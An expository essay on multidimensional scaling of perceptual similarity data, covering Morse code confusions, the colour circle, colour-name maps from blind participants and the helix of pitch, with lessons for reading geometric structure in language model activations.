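# What Psychological Scaling of Perceptual Spaces Teaches About Reading Machine Representations

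## How can judgements of similarity be turned into a map?

Multidimensional scaling (MDS) is a family of methods for turning a table of similarities into a map. Each object becomes a point, and the methods compute positions that put similar objects close together and dissimilar objects far apart. Psychologists developed MDS from the late 1930s onwards, largely to study perception. They asked people to judge how alike pairs of colours, tones or other stimuli were. From these judgements alone, they tried to recover a perceptual space, a set of points, one per stimulus, in which distance stands for dissimilarity. The best-known results are a circle of hues and a helix of musical pitches, and psychologists argued for decades about what such shapes prove.

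Much the same question has come up for language models. A language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, and researchers in interpretability (the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs) have found circles, curves and helices in those lists. Their tools are closely related to MDS. The most common one, principal component analysis, gives the same picture as the oldest form of MDS, so these researchers can make many of the mistakes that psychologists learned to look for.

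### The data

Multidimensional scaling (MDS) builds a map from a table of distances, the reverse of measuring distances on a map. Groenen and Borg (2013), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Multidimensional Scaling*, reproduce a sheet from 1635 that prints the distances between the towns of County Durham beside a map of the county, and they treat it as a forerunner of the method. Unlike the distance between two towns, the distance between two colours as a person sees them can't be measured, so psychologists have to get their dissimilarities from behaviour.

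Researchers can ask people to rate how similar two items are, say from 0 for "completely different" to 10 for "identical". They can also count how often people confuse two items, assuming that people mix up things that seem alike. Or they can ask only for choices. In the method of triads, a person decides whether item A is closer to B or to C. In an odd-one-out task, the person sees three items and picks the one that fits least, which implies that the other two are more alike than either is to the one picked.

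Morse code provides a classic set of confusions. In an experiment that Ernst Rothkopf published in 1957, and that Groenen and Borg use as their example, 598 people who did not know the code listened to pairs of signals and said whether the two were the same or different. There were 36 signals, for the letters and digits, and each person judged 351 pairs. Listeners rarely confused A (short-long) with B (long-short-short-short), doing so 4 percent of the time in one order of presentation and 5 percent in the other. They confused B with D (long-short-short) much more often, at 31 percent in one order and 62 percent in the other. Because a distance is the same in both directions, the analyst averages the two rates. The analyst also drops the rates for a signal paired with itself. Researchers disagree about whether to treat such asymmetries as error, as part of a larger dispute about whether distance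 can represent similarity at all.

The map from these data has the long signals in one corner and the short ones in the opposite corner. Signals with more long beeps lie higher. Nobody had given the program the length or make-up of any signal, and neither pattern is easy to see in a table of 36 rows and 36 columns.

The traditional assumption behind treating judgements as distances, as Groenen and Borg describe it, is that a person who compares two objects places both in a mental space whose axes are the objects' attributes, takes the difference on each attribute, and adds the differences into one overall impression. The formula for distance does roughly the same calculation. This assumption is a hypothesis about the mind, and MDS does not test it directly. MDS produces a map from any table, and only the fit of the map gives some indication of whether a map was appropriate.

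### Classical scaling

The oldest workable method, now usually called classical MDS, treats the dissimilarities as real distances and solves for the points with algebra. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) derive it clearly in *Horseshoes in Multidimensional Scaling and Local Kernel Methods* and cite Young and Householder (1938) and Torgerson (1952) as the early references.

The idea is to get from distances to dot products, because a table of dot products is easy to turn into coordinates. Write xᵢ for the unknown position of object i. The squared distance between two objects is

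dᵢⱼ² = |xᵢ|² + |xⱼ|² − 2 xᵢ·xⱼ

The last term holds the dot product, and the first two are in the way. But |xᵢ|² is the same all along row i of the table, and |xⱼ|² is the same all down column j. Subtracting from every entry the mean of its row and the mean of its column, and adding back the mean of the whole table, removes both. This step, double-centring, leaves −2 xᵢ·xⱼ, provided that the origin sits at the average of all the points. Distances carry no information about the origin, so the analyst is free to put it there. The whole procedure is then:

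1. Square the distances, giving a table D₂.
2. Double-centre it and multiply by −½: S = −½ H D₂ H. Here H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ is the matrix that subtracts means, with n the number of objects, I the identity matrix and 1 a column of ones.
3. Find the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of S.
4. Multiply each eigenvector, taken at length one, by the square root of its eigenvalue. The results are the coordinates of the points, one axis per eigenvector.

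A small example is four points spaced equally around a circle of radius 1. Neighbours are √2 apart and opposite points are 2 apart, so the squared distances are 2 and 4. Every row of D₂ has mean 2, as does the whole matrix, so double-centring here subtracts 2 from each entry. Each cell in the table below gives the squared distance followed by the entry of S.

| | East | North | West | South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
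| East | 0 → 1 | 2 → 0 | 4 → −1 | 2 → 0 |
| North | 2 → 0 | 0 → 1 | 2 → 0 | 4 → −1 |
| West | 4 → −1 | 2 → 0 | 0 → 1 | 2 → 0 |
| South | 2 → 0 | 4 → −1 | 2 → 0 | 0 → 1 |

The eigenvalues of S are 2, 2, 0 and 0. Two are positive, so the points need two dimensions. The matching eigenvectors are (1, 0, −1, 0)/√2 and (0, 1, 0, −1)/√2. Multiplying them by √2 gives East the coordinates (1, 0), North (0, 1), West (−1, 0) and South (0, −1), which recovers the circle. Rotating or reflecting the points changes no distance, so the map's orientation is arbitrary, and giving an axis a meaning requires a separate argument.

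Real tables of distances are almost never exactly Euclidean, and when they aren't, some eigenvalues are negative. Suppose the distances between the same four points had been measured along the circumference, giving π/2 for neighbours and π for opposites. The eigenvalues would be 4.93, 4.93, 0 and −2.47, and the negative one means that no set of points in any flat space has those distances. The usual remedy is to keep the largest positive eigenvalues and discard the rest. Here that still gives a circle, but it places neighbours 2.22 apart instead of 1.57.

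A further difficulty is that ratings have no natural zero. If three points lie on a line at distances 1, 1 and 2, and a person rates every distance half a unit too low, the ratings are 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. No three points can have these distances, because the longest exceeds the sum of the other two. Torgerson's procedure therefore estimates a constant and adds it to every entry before squaring. This works if people's ratings differ from the true distances by a constant, but there was never much reason to think the difference is that simple.

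### Rank order alone

Roger Shepard, a psychologist at Bell Telephone Laboratories, came to the problem from the study of learning. An animal or person who has learned to respond to one stimulus will also respond to similar ones, but less often. Shepard wanted to know how the response falls off with distance in perceptual space. He needed the distances to find this curve, but classical MDS could compute them only if he assumed the curve first.

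Shepard (1962), in *The Analysis of Proximities*, solved this by assuming only that the curve relating similarity to distance never turns back up. His computer program reconstructs a set of points from data that are some unknown, fixed, monotonic function of the distances, so only the rank order of the data matters. The program started with enough dimensions to satisfy the rank order perfectly (one fewer than the number of points is always enough), then reduced the number of dimensions while preserving the order as far as possible. Meulman's short history of the method, *Nonmetric Multidimensional Scaling*, quotes Shepard's recollection that the process first settled on a stable map on 17 March 1961.

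Shepard's program had no explicit measure of how good a map was. A colleague at Bell Labs supplied one. Kruskal (1964), in *Multidimensional Scaling by Optimizing Goodness of Fit to a Nonmetric Hypothesis*, took as the basic hypothesis that dissimilarities and distances rise together, defined a number for the departure from it, and looked for the map that makes the number smallest. The number is called stress:

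stress = √( Σ (dᵢⱼ − d̂ᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ² )

The sums run over all pairs, and the dᵢⱼ are the distances on the map. Monotone regression computes the d̂ᵢⱼ, the set of numbers that fits those distances most closely without ever decreasing as the dissimilarity increases.

Suppose that people find A and B the most alike of three items, then B and C, then A and C, and that on the current map these pairs lie 3, 2 and 4 apart. The first two are in the wrong order. Monotone regression replaces both with their average, giving 2.5, 2.5 and 4. The squared errors add up to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, the squared distances to 29, and the stress is √(0.5/29), or about 0.13. The program then moves the points a little in whatever direction lowers the stress, computes new d̂ values, and repeats. Without the denominator it could always win by shrinking the map to a single point. (Some texts, Groenen and Borg among them,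 print the formula without the square root, so stress values from different sources may not be comparable.)

Classical MDS uses algebra that always reaches the best solution by its own criterion. Kruskal's method instead improves a map step by step, so it can stop at an arrangement that is far from the best but that no small move improves. Groenen and Borg report that this happens often in two or three dimensions, so analysts usually run the program from many starting positions.

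The plot of map distance against dissimilarity, with one dot per pair, is now called the Shepard diagram. A tight band of dots means a good fit, and the shape of the band is the unknown curve Shepard wanted to find. The diagram also helps check a map whose fit looks too good. If the dots fall into two or three flat steps, the program has kept little of the data beyond a division into near and far.

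### Why order is nearly enough

Ranks can yield distances because there are so many of them. In two dimensions, 36 points have 72 coordinates. Four of these are arbitrary, because moving, turning or rescaling the whole map doesn't change the ranks, so 68 numbers remain to be found. But 36 points make 630 pairs, and putting 630 distances in order imposes 629 separate inequalities. Each inequality is a weak constraint. For example, if A is nearer to B than to C, we know only that A is on B's side of the line midway between B and C. Many such lines, crossing at many angles, confine A to a small region.

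With a finite number of points, every point can still move slightly without changing the order of the distances. Mathematicians have therefore asked what happens as the points fill up a region. In *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Multidimensional Scaling, Including Internal and External Unfolding*, Arias-Castro, Berenfeld and Kane (2023) retell an argument that Shepard gave in 1966. If two maps of the same objects agree on every comparison of the form "A is nearer to B than to C", then all the points at one distance from A on the first map must lie at one distance from A on the second. Going from one map to the other therefore takes spheres to spheres. The only transformations that do this are changes of position, orientation and size, and inversions, which turn a sphere inside out. Inversions change the order of the distances, so the two maps must have the same shape.

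Arias-Castro and colleagues point out that Shepard tacitly assumed the second map fills the whole space, and they give a proof without that assumption. Arias-Castro (2015) showed in *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding* that, for finite samples, the recovered map approaches the true one as the points become dense. If the data rank all pairs against each other, the error shrinks at least in proportion to the largest gap in the sample. For triads, the map also converges, but there is no proof of the same rate.

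These theorems assume error-free data from a true arrangement of points, and they require the points to fill out a region of the space, which points along a curve do not do. If some points lie along a straight line and the same number lie at the same spacing along a half-circle, the two arrangements give exactly the same ranks, because straight-line distance across a half-circle always grows with distance along it. No method that uses ranks alone can tell the line from the arc. For points on a full circle or a sphere, however, Coda and Arias-Castro (2026) proved in *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling* that complete triad data do fix the arrangement in the limit, up to rotation and reflection, provided the analyst knows beforehand that the points lie on such a shape.

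In *Nonmetric Multidimensional Scaling* (1970), Forrest Young scaled artificial data with known distances and found that the method recovers those distances despite random error, so long as the dissimilarities sufficiently outnumber the coordinates. The Morse signals have 630 dissimilarities for 72 coordinates, while the seven days of the week, a favourite test case in language models, have 21 for 14.

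### How many dimensions?

Adding a dimension never worsens the best possible fit, so good fit alone cannot determine how many dimensions to use. In classical MDS, one ranks the eigenvalues by size and keeps those that are clearly larger than the rest. The four points on the circle are the ideal case, with two large eigenvalues and the rest zero. In nonmetric MDS, one finds the best map in one dimension, then two, then three, and looks for the point after which the stress stops falling much. Shepard's rule was to use the fewest dimensions that kept the departure from the rank order acceptably small.

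The acceptable level of stress depends on the number of points. Stress rises steeply up to about 30 points and slowly after that, so a fixed cut-off makes little sense. The two-dimensional Morse map has a stress of 0.18, which is respectable for 36 stimuli but would be unimpressive for eight. Tables of random numbers for six or seven objects very often fit well in two dimensions. Low stress on so few points is therefore hardly evidence of anything, and it is sensible to compare it with the stress of random tables of the same size. Most analysts also ask whether an extra dimension can be interpreted and whether it appears again in new data. Both questions require judgement, so analysts may see what they expected to see. Some MDS methods also tend to produce rings and horseshoes from data that contain neither.

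### Vectors inside a model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it computes a vector, often several thousand numbers long, and revises it in a series of steps called layers. The vector at a given layer is the token's activation at that layer. To study how a model represents the months, a researcher might feed it sentences containing each month, record the activations at one layer, and average them separately for each month to get twelve vectors.

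A researcher who already has a property in mind can train a probe, a simple model (often a linear regression) that predicts the property from the activations. To see how the activations are arranged as a whole, the researcher needs a measure of distance or similarity between them. Two choices are Euclidean distance and cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths and depends only on the angle between them. The two measures rank pairs of vectors in the same order of similarity when all the vectors have length one, because the squared distance is then 2 minus twice the cosine, but they can rank pairs differently when lengths vary.

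Activations with several thousand dimensions cannot be plotted directly. The usual way to reduce them is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a cloud of points varies most and plots the points along the first two or three. John Gower showed in 1966 that this is equivalent to classical MDS on the Euclidean distances between the points. If X is the table of centred activations, with one row per item, PCA uses XᵀX and classical MDS uses XXᵀ. The two matrices have the same non-zero eigenvalues and lead to the same coordinates, so a PCA plot of twelve months is also a classical MDS map of them. The equivalence extends to some nonlinear versions of PCA. Diaconis and colleagues note that kernel PCA, which replaces dot products with a chosen similarity function, amounts to metric MDS whenever that function depends only on the distance between two points.

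When we compare a model with people, or one model with another, the axes of the two spaces are unrelated, so we compare the tables instead of the points. Representational similarity analysis, which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini introduced to neuroscience in 2008, lists the dissimilarities of all pairs in each system and correlates the two lists, often by rank. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses tables of similarities. In its simplest form, it multiplies the two systems' double-centred tables (the same S as in classical MDS) entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the total by the sizes of both tables, where a table's size is the square root of its summed squares. The score runs from 0 to 1.

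The two scores can disagree badly. If the four points on the circle are squashed onto the east–west line, North and South both land in the middle. CKA between the circle and the squashed version is 4/√(8 × 4), or about 0.71, because one of two equally important dimensions is unchanged. The correlation between the two lists of distances is exactly zero. The two opposite pairs are the farthest apart on the circle, but on the line East and West are still the farthest apart while North and South coincide. A report that two representations "align at 0.7" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which score it used.

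Psychologists cannot observe a person's perceptual space directly. They observe responses and infer points from them, under assumptions about how distance turns into a rating or a confusion. With a model, researchers can read the points directly but have to infer the distances between them. They choose the layer, the token, whether to subtract the mean, and whether to measure by angle or by length, and each choice can change the map. Two activations may also differ mainly along directions that have no effect on anything the model computes afterwards, yet Euclidean distance counts those differences in full. A psychologist's data record what people did, so they exclude differences that affected no response.

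## How did scaling recover the colour circle?

The best-known map in the scaling literature comes from a colour experiment that the Swedish psychologist Gösta Ekman published in 1954. Ekman showed 31 observers 14 lights, each of roughly a single wavelength, from violet at 434 nanometres to red at 674. The observers rated the similarity of each of the 91 pairs from 0 (none) to 4 (identical). Ekman averaged the ratings and divided them by 4, which puts every similarity between 0 and 1, according to RDocumentation's entry on the data.

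*Multidimensional Scaling* (Groenen and van de Velden, 2004) gives the whole table as dissimilarities (1 minus the similarity). The rows below, converted back to similarities, compare three of the lights with some of the others.

| | 434 | 465 | 504 | 555 | 584 | 610 | 651 | 674 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 434 nm (violet) | – | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 504 nm (green) | 0.06 | 0.17 | – | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
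| 674 nm (red) | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.76 | – |

Similarity to the green light falls in both directions along the spectrum, as it would if hue simply followed wavelength. Similarity to the violet light falls to 0.02 at 584 nm, a yellow, and then rises again towards the red end. Violet and red are more similar than 54 of the other 90 pairs in the table, whereas they would be the least similar pair if the lights lay along a straight line.

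The similarity of 0.16 between violet and red is still low. The evidence for a circle is that the similarities to violet rise at every step from 584 to 674 nm, as do the similarities to the neighbouring light at 445 nm. If observers had simply rated every very different pair at about 0, the similarities to violet would have levelled off.

### Five factors or one circle

Ekman used factor analysis, a method designed for tables of correlations, and obtained five factors rather than a circle. He identified the factors with violet, blue, green, yellow and red. Eight years later Shepard ran Ekman's table through his new rank-order program, and the 14 lights fell close to a circle in two dimensions, in order of wavelength. Shepard had already tested the program on artificial data, where it recovered a known arrangement of points whichever monotonic transformation he applied to the distances.

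Four of Ekman's lights are enough to show why the two methods disagree: 465 nm (blue), 504 nm (green), 584 nm (yellow) and 674 nm (red). No two of them have a similarity above 0.23. Factor analysis represents each light as a vector, fitted so that the dot product of any two vectors is close to the similarity between their lights. The vectors for these four lights must therefore be nearly at right angles to one another, which requires four dimensions. With a few more lights, a fifth factor is unsurprising.

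Distances constrain a solution less, particularly when only their order counts. If the four lights are placed around a four-sided figure in order of wavelength, the dissimilarities along its sides are 0.83 (blue to green), 0.86 (green to yellow), 0.77 (yellow to red) and 0.97 (red to blue). Those along its diagonals are 0.98 (blue to yellow) and 0.99 (green to red). Both diagonals are longer than all four sides, so a four-sided figure in the plane can satisfy this part of the ranking. The diagonals of a square are 41 percent longer than its sides. The differences here are smaller, but a program that uses only ranks can stretch the diagonals.

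Groenen and van de Velden also get a circular map in two dimensions when they treat the dissimilarities as proportional to distance, so the circle does not depend entirely on using ranks. But that map places similar lights too close together and very different ones too far apart. This pattern of errors disappears and the fit improves when they require only that the order of the dissimilarities be kept. Observers seem to compress large differences into the top of the scale, which is one sign of a wider problem, that small colour differences do not add up to large ones.

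### What the ring says about hue

Wavelength is a single quantity, and nothing in the physics of light brings 674 nm back towards 434 nm, so the bend comes from the observer's perception. Isaac Newton had already joined the ends of the spectrum into a circle, so Shepard's result was valuable as a test of the method rather than as a discovery about colour. The method had recovered a known structure from a list of ratings, without any information about wavelength.

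The map does add some detail about spacing, since equal steps in wavelength are unequal steps round the ring. The step from 504 to 537 nm has a dissimilarity of 0.38, while the slightly shorter step from 555 to 584 nm has 0.67 because it crosses from green to yellow.

The ring also has a gap between violet and red, which at 0.84 are further apart than any two neighbours in the spectrum (the next widest step is the 0.67 just mentioned). The purples and magentas belong in this gap. People see them when light from both ends of the spectrum reaches the eye together, and no single wavelength produces them. Ekman used only single wavelengths, so none of his stimuli fell in the gap. Strictly, his data show an arc whose ends curve towards each other, and the last part of the circle is an inference.

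Ekman chose lights that varied mainly in hue, which is why the middle of the ring is empty and the map has only two dimensions. Pale and greyish colours would lie inside the ring, and differences in lightness would require a third dimension, so the map does not show that colour as a whole is two-dimensional.

### Testing the circle as a hypothesis

A more careful way to check for a circle than judging the plot by eye is to force the points onto one and measure how much worse the fit becomes. Borg and Groenen did this with Ekman's data in their textbook on MDS, and Voteview's *The Color Circle* reproduces the result. The stress is 0.0316 when the points can go anywhere in the plane and 0.0374 when they are held to a circle.

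The circular map can never fit better than the free one, because a free map can also place its points on a circle. A free map of 14 points has 24 adjustable numbers, once position, orientation and size are set aside. A circular map has 13, one for each point's angle, minus one because the whole ring can turn. Borg and Groenen removed 11 of the 24 adjustable numbers, and the stress rose by less than 0.006. Ratings always contain some error, and a program will use any spare numbers to fit it. Since the stress rose so little, the free map's departures from the circle are probably mostly noise.

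How small a rise has to be is a matter of judgement. Borg, Groenen and Mair (2018), in *Applied Multidimensional Scaling and Unfolding*, run the same kind of test on data about personal values, where theory predicts a circle, and on data about the similarity of countries, where there is no reason to expect one.

| Data | Points | Stress, free map | Stress, circle | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
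| Colours | 14 | 0.032 | 0.037 | 18% |
| Personal values | 10 | 0.051 | 0.085 | 67% |
| Countries | 12 | 0.225 | 0.271 | 20% |

The comparison is rough because the programs and stress formulas differ, but it is a reason to be cautious about the percentage increase in stress. By that measure, the countries do almost as well as the colours. Their free map was already fairly close to a ring, and only France and Congo had to move much. But their stress was high to begin with, so the constraint made a bad map slightly worse. The colours support a circle because their map fits well both before and after the constraint.

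Borg and colleagues add that a perfect circle is rarely a meaningful theory by itself, but becomes interesting when the theory also predicts the order of the points. For colours, the order on the map matches the order of the spectrum. This supports a circle less than it seems to, because hues arranged along a line would have the same order. Only a closed or nearly closed curve predicts the rise in similarity between the two ends of the spectrum.

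### Names instead of colours

Ekman's observers looked at lights, so the circle may reflect something about vision. Shepard and Lynn Cooper tested this by asking some people to judge colours they could not see. In their 1992 study, *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted*, participants ranked all 36 pairs of nine hues by similarity, working either from the names alone or from the colours themselves. Some participants had normal vision, some had one of three types of colour-blindness, and some had been totally blind since birth.

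People with normal vision produced the same circle from names as from colours. Colour-blind people also produced a normal circle from names, but when they judged the actual colours, the circle collapsed along the red-green direction. (Some MDS methods describe such observers by giving one axis of a shared map less weight.) Of their two maps of the same nine colours, only the one from colours reflects what they can distinguish by eye, since the one from names includes distinctions they do not see.

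Shepard and Cooper held that both kinds of judgement draw on a single internal representation of colour. The colour-blind results seem hard to reconcile with at least the simplest form of this view. It is easier to suppose that people hold some knowledge about colour words separately from their colour perception, and that the two happen to agree in people with normal vision.

The totally blind participants did less well. All of them fell outside the range of people with normal colour vision, though some overlapped with the colour-blind. *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics* (Marmor, 1978) describes an earlier manuscript of the same research, with 14 sighted, 11 colour-blind and 6 blind participants. The blind group's map had two loose clusters, with red, orange, yellow and gold in one and green, turquoise, blue, purple and violet in the other. The group knew which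 colours were warm and which were cool, but their map had almost no trace of a circle.

Shepard and Cooper also tested a rod monochromat, a person who sees no hues because their eyes lack working cones, the cells that make colour vision possible. This participant came roughly as close to the normal pattern as people with ordinary sight did. One person is weak evidence, but if the case is typical, never having experienced hue does not fully explain the blind participants' trouble. Sight of any kind may make it easier to learn colour words, for example by letting a child see which objects people are talking about.

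### Can people who have never seen learn the circle?

Marmor repeated the experiment with more people and got a different result. Her participants were 48 college students: 16 diagnosed as totally blind by six months of age, 16 who had lost their sight at about 15, and 16 with normal vision. The groups had similar verbal IQs. Participants read the 36 pairs of colour names, in braille or print, and ranked them by similarity. Marmor told them to count two colours as similar if they blended into each other, and gave the example of white passing through grey into black.

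All three groups produced a colour circle. The group blind from birth kept the spectral order except that it swapped gold with yellow and purple with violet. Nine names can go round a circle in 20,160 orders, and only 37 of those are this close to the spectral order, so the match is unlikely to be due to chance. Swapping purple with violet is barely a mistake, because purples lie between violet and red.

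The fit was much looser for the group blind from birth, however. A two-dimensional map accounted for 79 percent of the variance in the sighted group's data, 72 percent in the data of those who lost their sight later, and 44 percent in the data of those blind from birth. Each group's shared map accounted for more than half the variance in the individual data of all 16 sighted participants, but of only 7 of the 16 participants blind from birth, and for one of those 16 it accounted for 8 percent. The circle therefore describes what the group blind from birth knew collectively, and what some of its members knew individually, better than it describes what a typical member knew.

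This variation may explain much of the conflict with Shepard and Cooper. A sample of six from such a mixed population could easily include few people who know the whole circle. Marmor suggests the small sample and possible differences in age as reasons for the disagreement. Her study shows that a person can acquire a good map of colour names without ever having seen, but neither study supports the claim that blind people in general have the same map as sighted people.

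The source of this knowledge is less certain. Among the students blind from birth, five reported using the spectrum or a colour wheel and ten said they had not, but the two groups produced about equally good circles. This suggests that the students did not need to work out their answers from a memorised list of the rainbow's colours. When Marmor asked how they had learned about colours, they mentioned conversations about things like rubies and sunsets, and advice on how to dress for sighted company. Few recalled any formal teaching. She notes that dictionaries also contain such information. *Webster's Third*, for example, describes yellow as "somewhat less red than orange". A few dozen such comparisons would be enough to put nine colour names in order.

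A small experiment with sighted people suggests how such a map might develop. Izmailov and Sokolov (1992), in *A Semantic Space of Color Names*, taught three Russian participants made-up three-letter names for 20 colours, then had them rate the differences between the colours from the names alone. After a little training, the names fell into four clusters: violets, blues, greens, and everything from yellow to red. After more training, they formed the full circle. The blind participants' warm and cool clusters look like an even earlier stage of the same learning process. The comparison is only suggestive, because the Russian participants had seen the colours they were learning to name.

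*Redder reds, redder purples, but not redder blues* (2020) asked 20 people blind from birth and 15 sighted people how natural it sounded to call one object "redder" than another. Both groups found it most natural for two red objects and least natural for objects of quite different colours, such as a red mug and a blue one. So blind people know that red comes in degrees and which colours are close to it.

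Judy Kim and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University found that blind participants did not always agree with sighted ones about particular colour facts, such as that bananas are yellow (reported in Medical Xpress, 2021). But the two groups gave the same kinds of reasons for an object's colour, and made the same judgements about whether two objects of one kind would match in colour. This held for natural objects like fruits and gems and for manufactured ones like stop signs and coins. People without sight seem to learn general principles about colour more reliably than the colours of particular objects.

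Part of the colour circle can be learned from language, so finding it in someone's judgements of colour names does not show that the person sees colours. The same caution applies to a language model trained on text. Marmor separates knowing how colour words relate to one another from knowing which things they apply to. She expects that people blind from birth who suddenly gained sight could not point to the colours whose names they had arranged so well. A map made from similarity ratings of names would not reveal this inability, because the ratings measure only the relations between the words.

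## Is pitch a helix?

When a pianist plays every key from one C up to the next, the pitch rises at each step, yet many listeners hear the last note as a return to the first. The two Cs are an octave apart, which means the second has twice the frequency of the first. Psychologists therefore distinguish pitch height, how high or low a note sounds, from chroma, its position within the octave. Musicians write chroma as a letter, so every C has the same chroma but a different height.

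A straight scale cannot represent both. On a line, the higher C must lie farther from the lower C than any of the notes between them do, however parts of the line are stretched. The mel scale, the best-known psychological scale of pitch, has this limitation because it gives each frequency a single number. Psychologists built it in the 1930s from experiments in which listeners adjusted one tone until it sounded half as high as another. By the formula now in common use, the octave from 250 to 500 Hz covers 263 mels and the octave from 2,000 to 4,000 Hz covers 625. Octaves therefore vary in size on the mel scale, and their two ends are never close together.

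### The helix as a set of distances

The traditional solution, which goes back at least to Moritz Drobisch in the nineteenth century, is to coil the line into a helix with one turn per octave. If p is a note's pitch in octaves above some starting note, its position is

(r cos 2πp, r sin 2πp, hp)

Here r is the radius of the coil and h is the height it gains in one octave. The squared distance between two notes that are Δ octaves apart is

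d² = 4r² sin²(πΔ) + h²Δ²

The first term comes from chroma and the second from height. For an octave (Δ = 1) the first term is zero, so the squared distance is h². For a tritone, which is half an octave or six semitones, it is 4r² + h²/4. The octave is therefore closer than the tritone when h² is less than 4r² + h²/4, or when h is less than about 2.3r. Stronger claims about the octave need a flatter coil:

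| Claim | True when |
|---|---|
| Distance falls again at some point before the octave | h < 2.9r |
| An octave is closer than a tritone | h < 2.3r |
| An octave is closer than a major seventh (11 semitones) | h < 1.3r |
| An octave is closer than a single semitone | h < 0.52r |

When the helix's rise per octave, h, is more than 2.9 times its radius, r, the distance between two notes always increases with the interval between them, as it does on a straight line. For evenly spaced notes, the two shapes then give the same rank order of distances, so nonmetric MDS could not tell them apart. Anyone who calls pitch a helix therefore claims very little unless they also give the ratio of h to r.

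### Tones without height

Ekman found the colour ring by collecting ratings and looking at the shape they made. In 1964, Shepard instead reasoned that if pitch height and chroma are separate dimensions, it should be possible to build sounds that keep chroma but lose height, which would flatten the helix into a circle.

*Pitch circularity from tones comprising full harmonic series* (Deutsch, Dooley and Henthorn, 2008) describes the sounds Shepard made. Each consisted of ten pure tones spaced an octave apart, loudest in the middle of the musical range and fading out towards both ends. To go up a semitone, Shepard raised all ten components by a semitone but kept the pattern of loudness fixed. After twelve steps, the components have moved up an octave, the top one has faded out, a new one has come in at the bottom, and the sound is the same as at the start. Listeners could hear each sound's chroma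 clearly, but its height was ambiguous.

Shepard played these tones in pairs and asked listeners whether the second was higher or lower than the first. When the tones were a short way apart on the circle, listeners always heard the pitch move along the shorter route, so each tone sounded higher than its neighbour on one side and lower than its neighbour on the other. They followed the shorter route less consistently at larger separations. At half an octave the two routes are equally long, and listeners answered "higher" and "lower" equally often, averaged over all starting notes. A sequence of upward semitone steps seems to climb for ever, even though it returns to its starting tone every twelve steps.

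These judgements are not transitive. Listeners judge each tone to be higher than the one before it, but they also judge the first to be higher than the last. This could not happen if each tone's pitch were a single number, so the pitches of these sounds cannot lie on a line. This argument does not depend on a scaling program, which might itself have bent a line into a curve.

Shepard's experiment shows that judgements of higher and lower can run in a circle, but it does not show that listeners hear notes an octave apart as alike. The set of tones is physically a circle, because twelve steps lead back to the same sound, and listeners may simply have matched each component with the nearest one in the next tone. Deutsch and colleagues cite work by Edward Burns (1981) and by Yoshitaka Nakajima and colleagues (1988) in which tones with components spaced at intervals other than the octave produced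 the same circular judgements.

Later work confirms the circle. *Introducing ART* (2024), a study of auditory memory, measured how round the map of Shepard tones is and obtained a circularity score of 0.99, about what a regular polygon with 19 sides would get. Nearly every participant's own map was close to a circle, so the shape does not come from averaging. However, the map does not determine which way an ambiguous pair will seem to move, because the tones played before the pair can change which direction people hear. *Decoding contextual influences on auditory perception from primary auditory cortex* reports recordings from single cells in ferrets and from magnetic sensors around people's heads (magnetoencephalography, or MEG). The direction people heard agreed with the activity of cells that prefer rising or falling sounds, but the distances between the tones, decoded from the same cells,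 predicted the opposite direction.

### Changing one dimension at a time

Most musical notes contain a full series of harmonics, at one, two, three and more times the lowest frequency. Deutsch and colleagues wanted to know whether such tones could also form a circle. Removing the odd harmonics from a 440 Hz note leaves 880 Hz, 1,760 Hz and so on, which are the harmonics of the note an octave higher. So they made twelve tones a semitone apart and weakened the odd harmonics by a further 3.5 decibels with each step down. The lowest tone had almost no odd harmonics left, so listeners heard it as higher than the highest tone, and the tones formed a circle.

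Sixteen students judged every ordered pair in two such sets, 132 pairs in each. Nonmetric MDS of their judgements produced rings with a stress of about 0.011, which is very low even for twelve points. But the students did not all hear the tones the same way. For six of them, a tone's position in the set determined at least 21 of the 24 judgements at the tritone, where neither route is shorter. These six also followed the shorter route less often at the other wide intervals. They seem to have used a cue to height that the manipulation had left in the sounds.

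In an earlier experiment, whose results Deutsch and colleagues summarise, Roy Patterson and colleagues (1993) held a note's chroma fixed and changed only its height. They weakened the note's odd harmonics in stages and asked listeners which octave it was in. With the odd harmonics 27 decibels down, listeners put the note about an octave higher. At 9 and 18 decibels down, they put it 29 and 77 percent of the way there, respectively. A sound can therefore go from one C to the next without passing through any of the notes between. A helix has no such path, because the space between its turns is empty. A better model is the whole surface of a cylinder, on which ordinary notes follow a helical path.

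In 1987, Kazuo Ueda and Kengo Ohgushi used MDS to study the components of pitch. Deutsch and colleagues cite the study as support for the helix and as evidence that listeners judge the relative height of octave-spaced tones by proximity.

### From one helix to a torus

A simple helix represents only the octave as a special interval. Western listeners also hear a close relation between notes a fifth (seven semitones) apart, such as C and G, but the helix puts them on nearly opposite sides of the coil. In *Geometrical approximations to the structure of musical pitch*, Shepard (1982) proposed a series of more elaborate shapes to account for this relation.

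The first is a double helix. On the simple helix each semitone turns the note by 30 degrees. If each semitone turns it by 210 degrees instead, seven semitones make four full turns and 30 degrees more, which puts G next to C. Twelve semitones make exactly seven turns, so octaves still line up. The notes now fall alternately on two strands, each of which climbs in steps of two semitones. A model with both kinds of turning needs a circle for chroma and a circle for fifths. Two circles require four dimensions, and together they form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Adding height makes five:

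(a cos 2πp, a sin 2πp, b cos 14πp, b sin 14πp, hp)

These shapes come more from symmetry than from scaling. A tune remains the same tune when it is moved to another key, so it is reasonable to require that an interval have the same length wherever it starts. If every semitone step must also move the whole structure rigidly, the notes can only lie on some combination of circles and a straight line, and requiring octaves to line up restricts how fast the notes can go around each circle. Researchers then need data to determine which circles are present and how large they are. Recovering a helix from ratings without any of these requirements is much stronger evidence than assuming them and finding that a helix fits.

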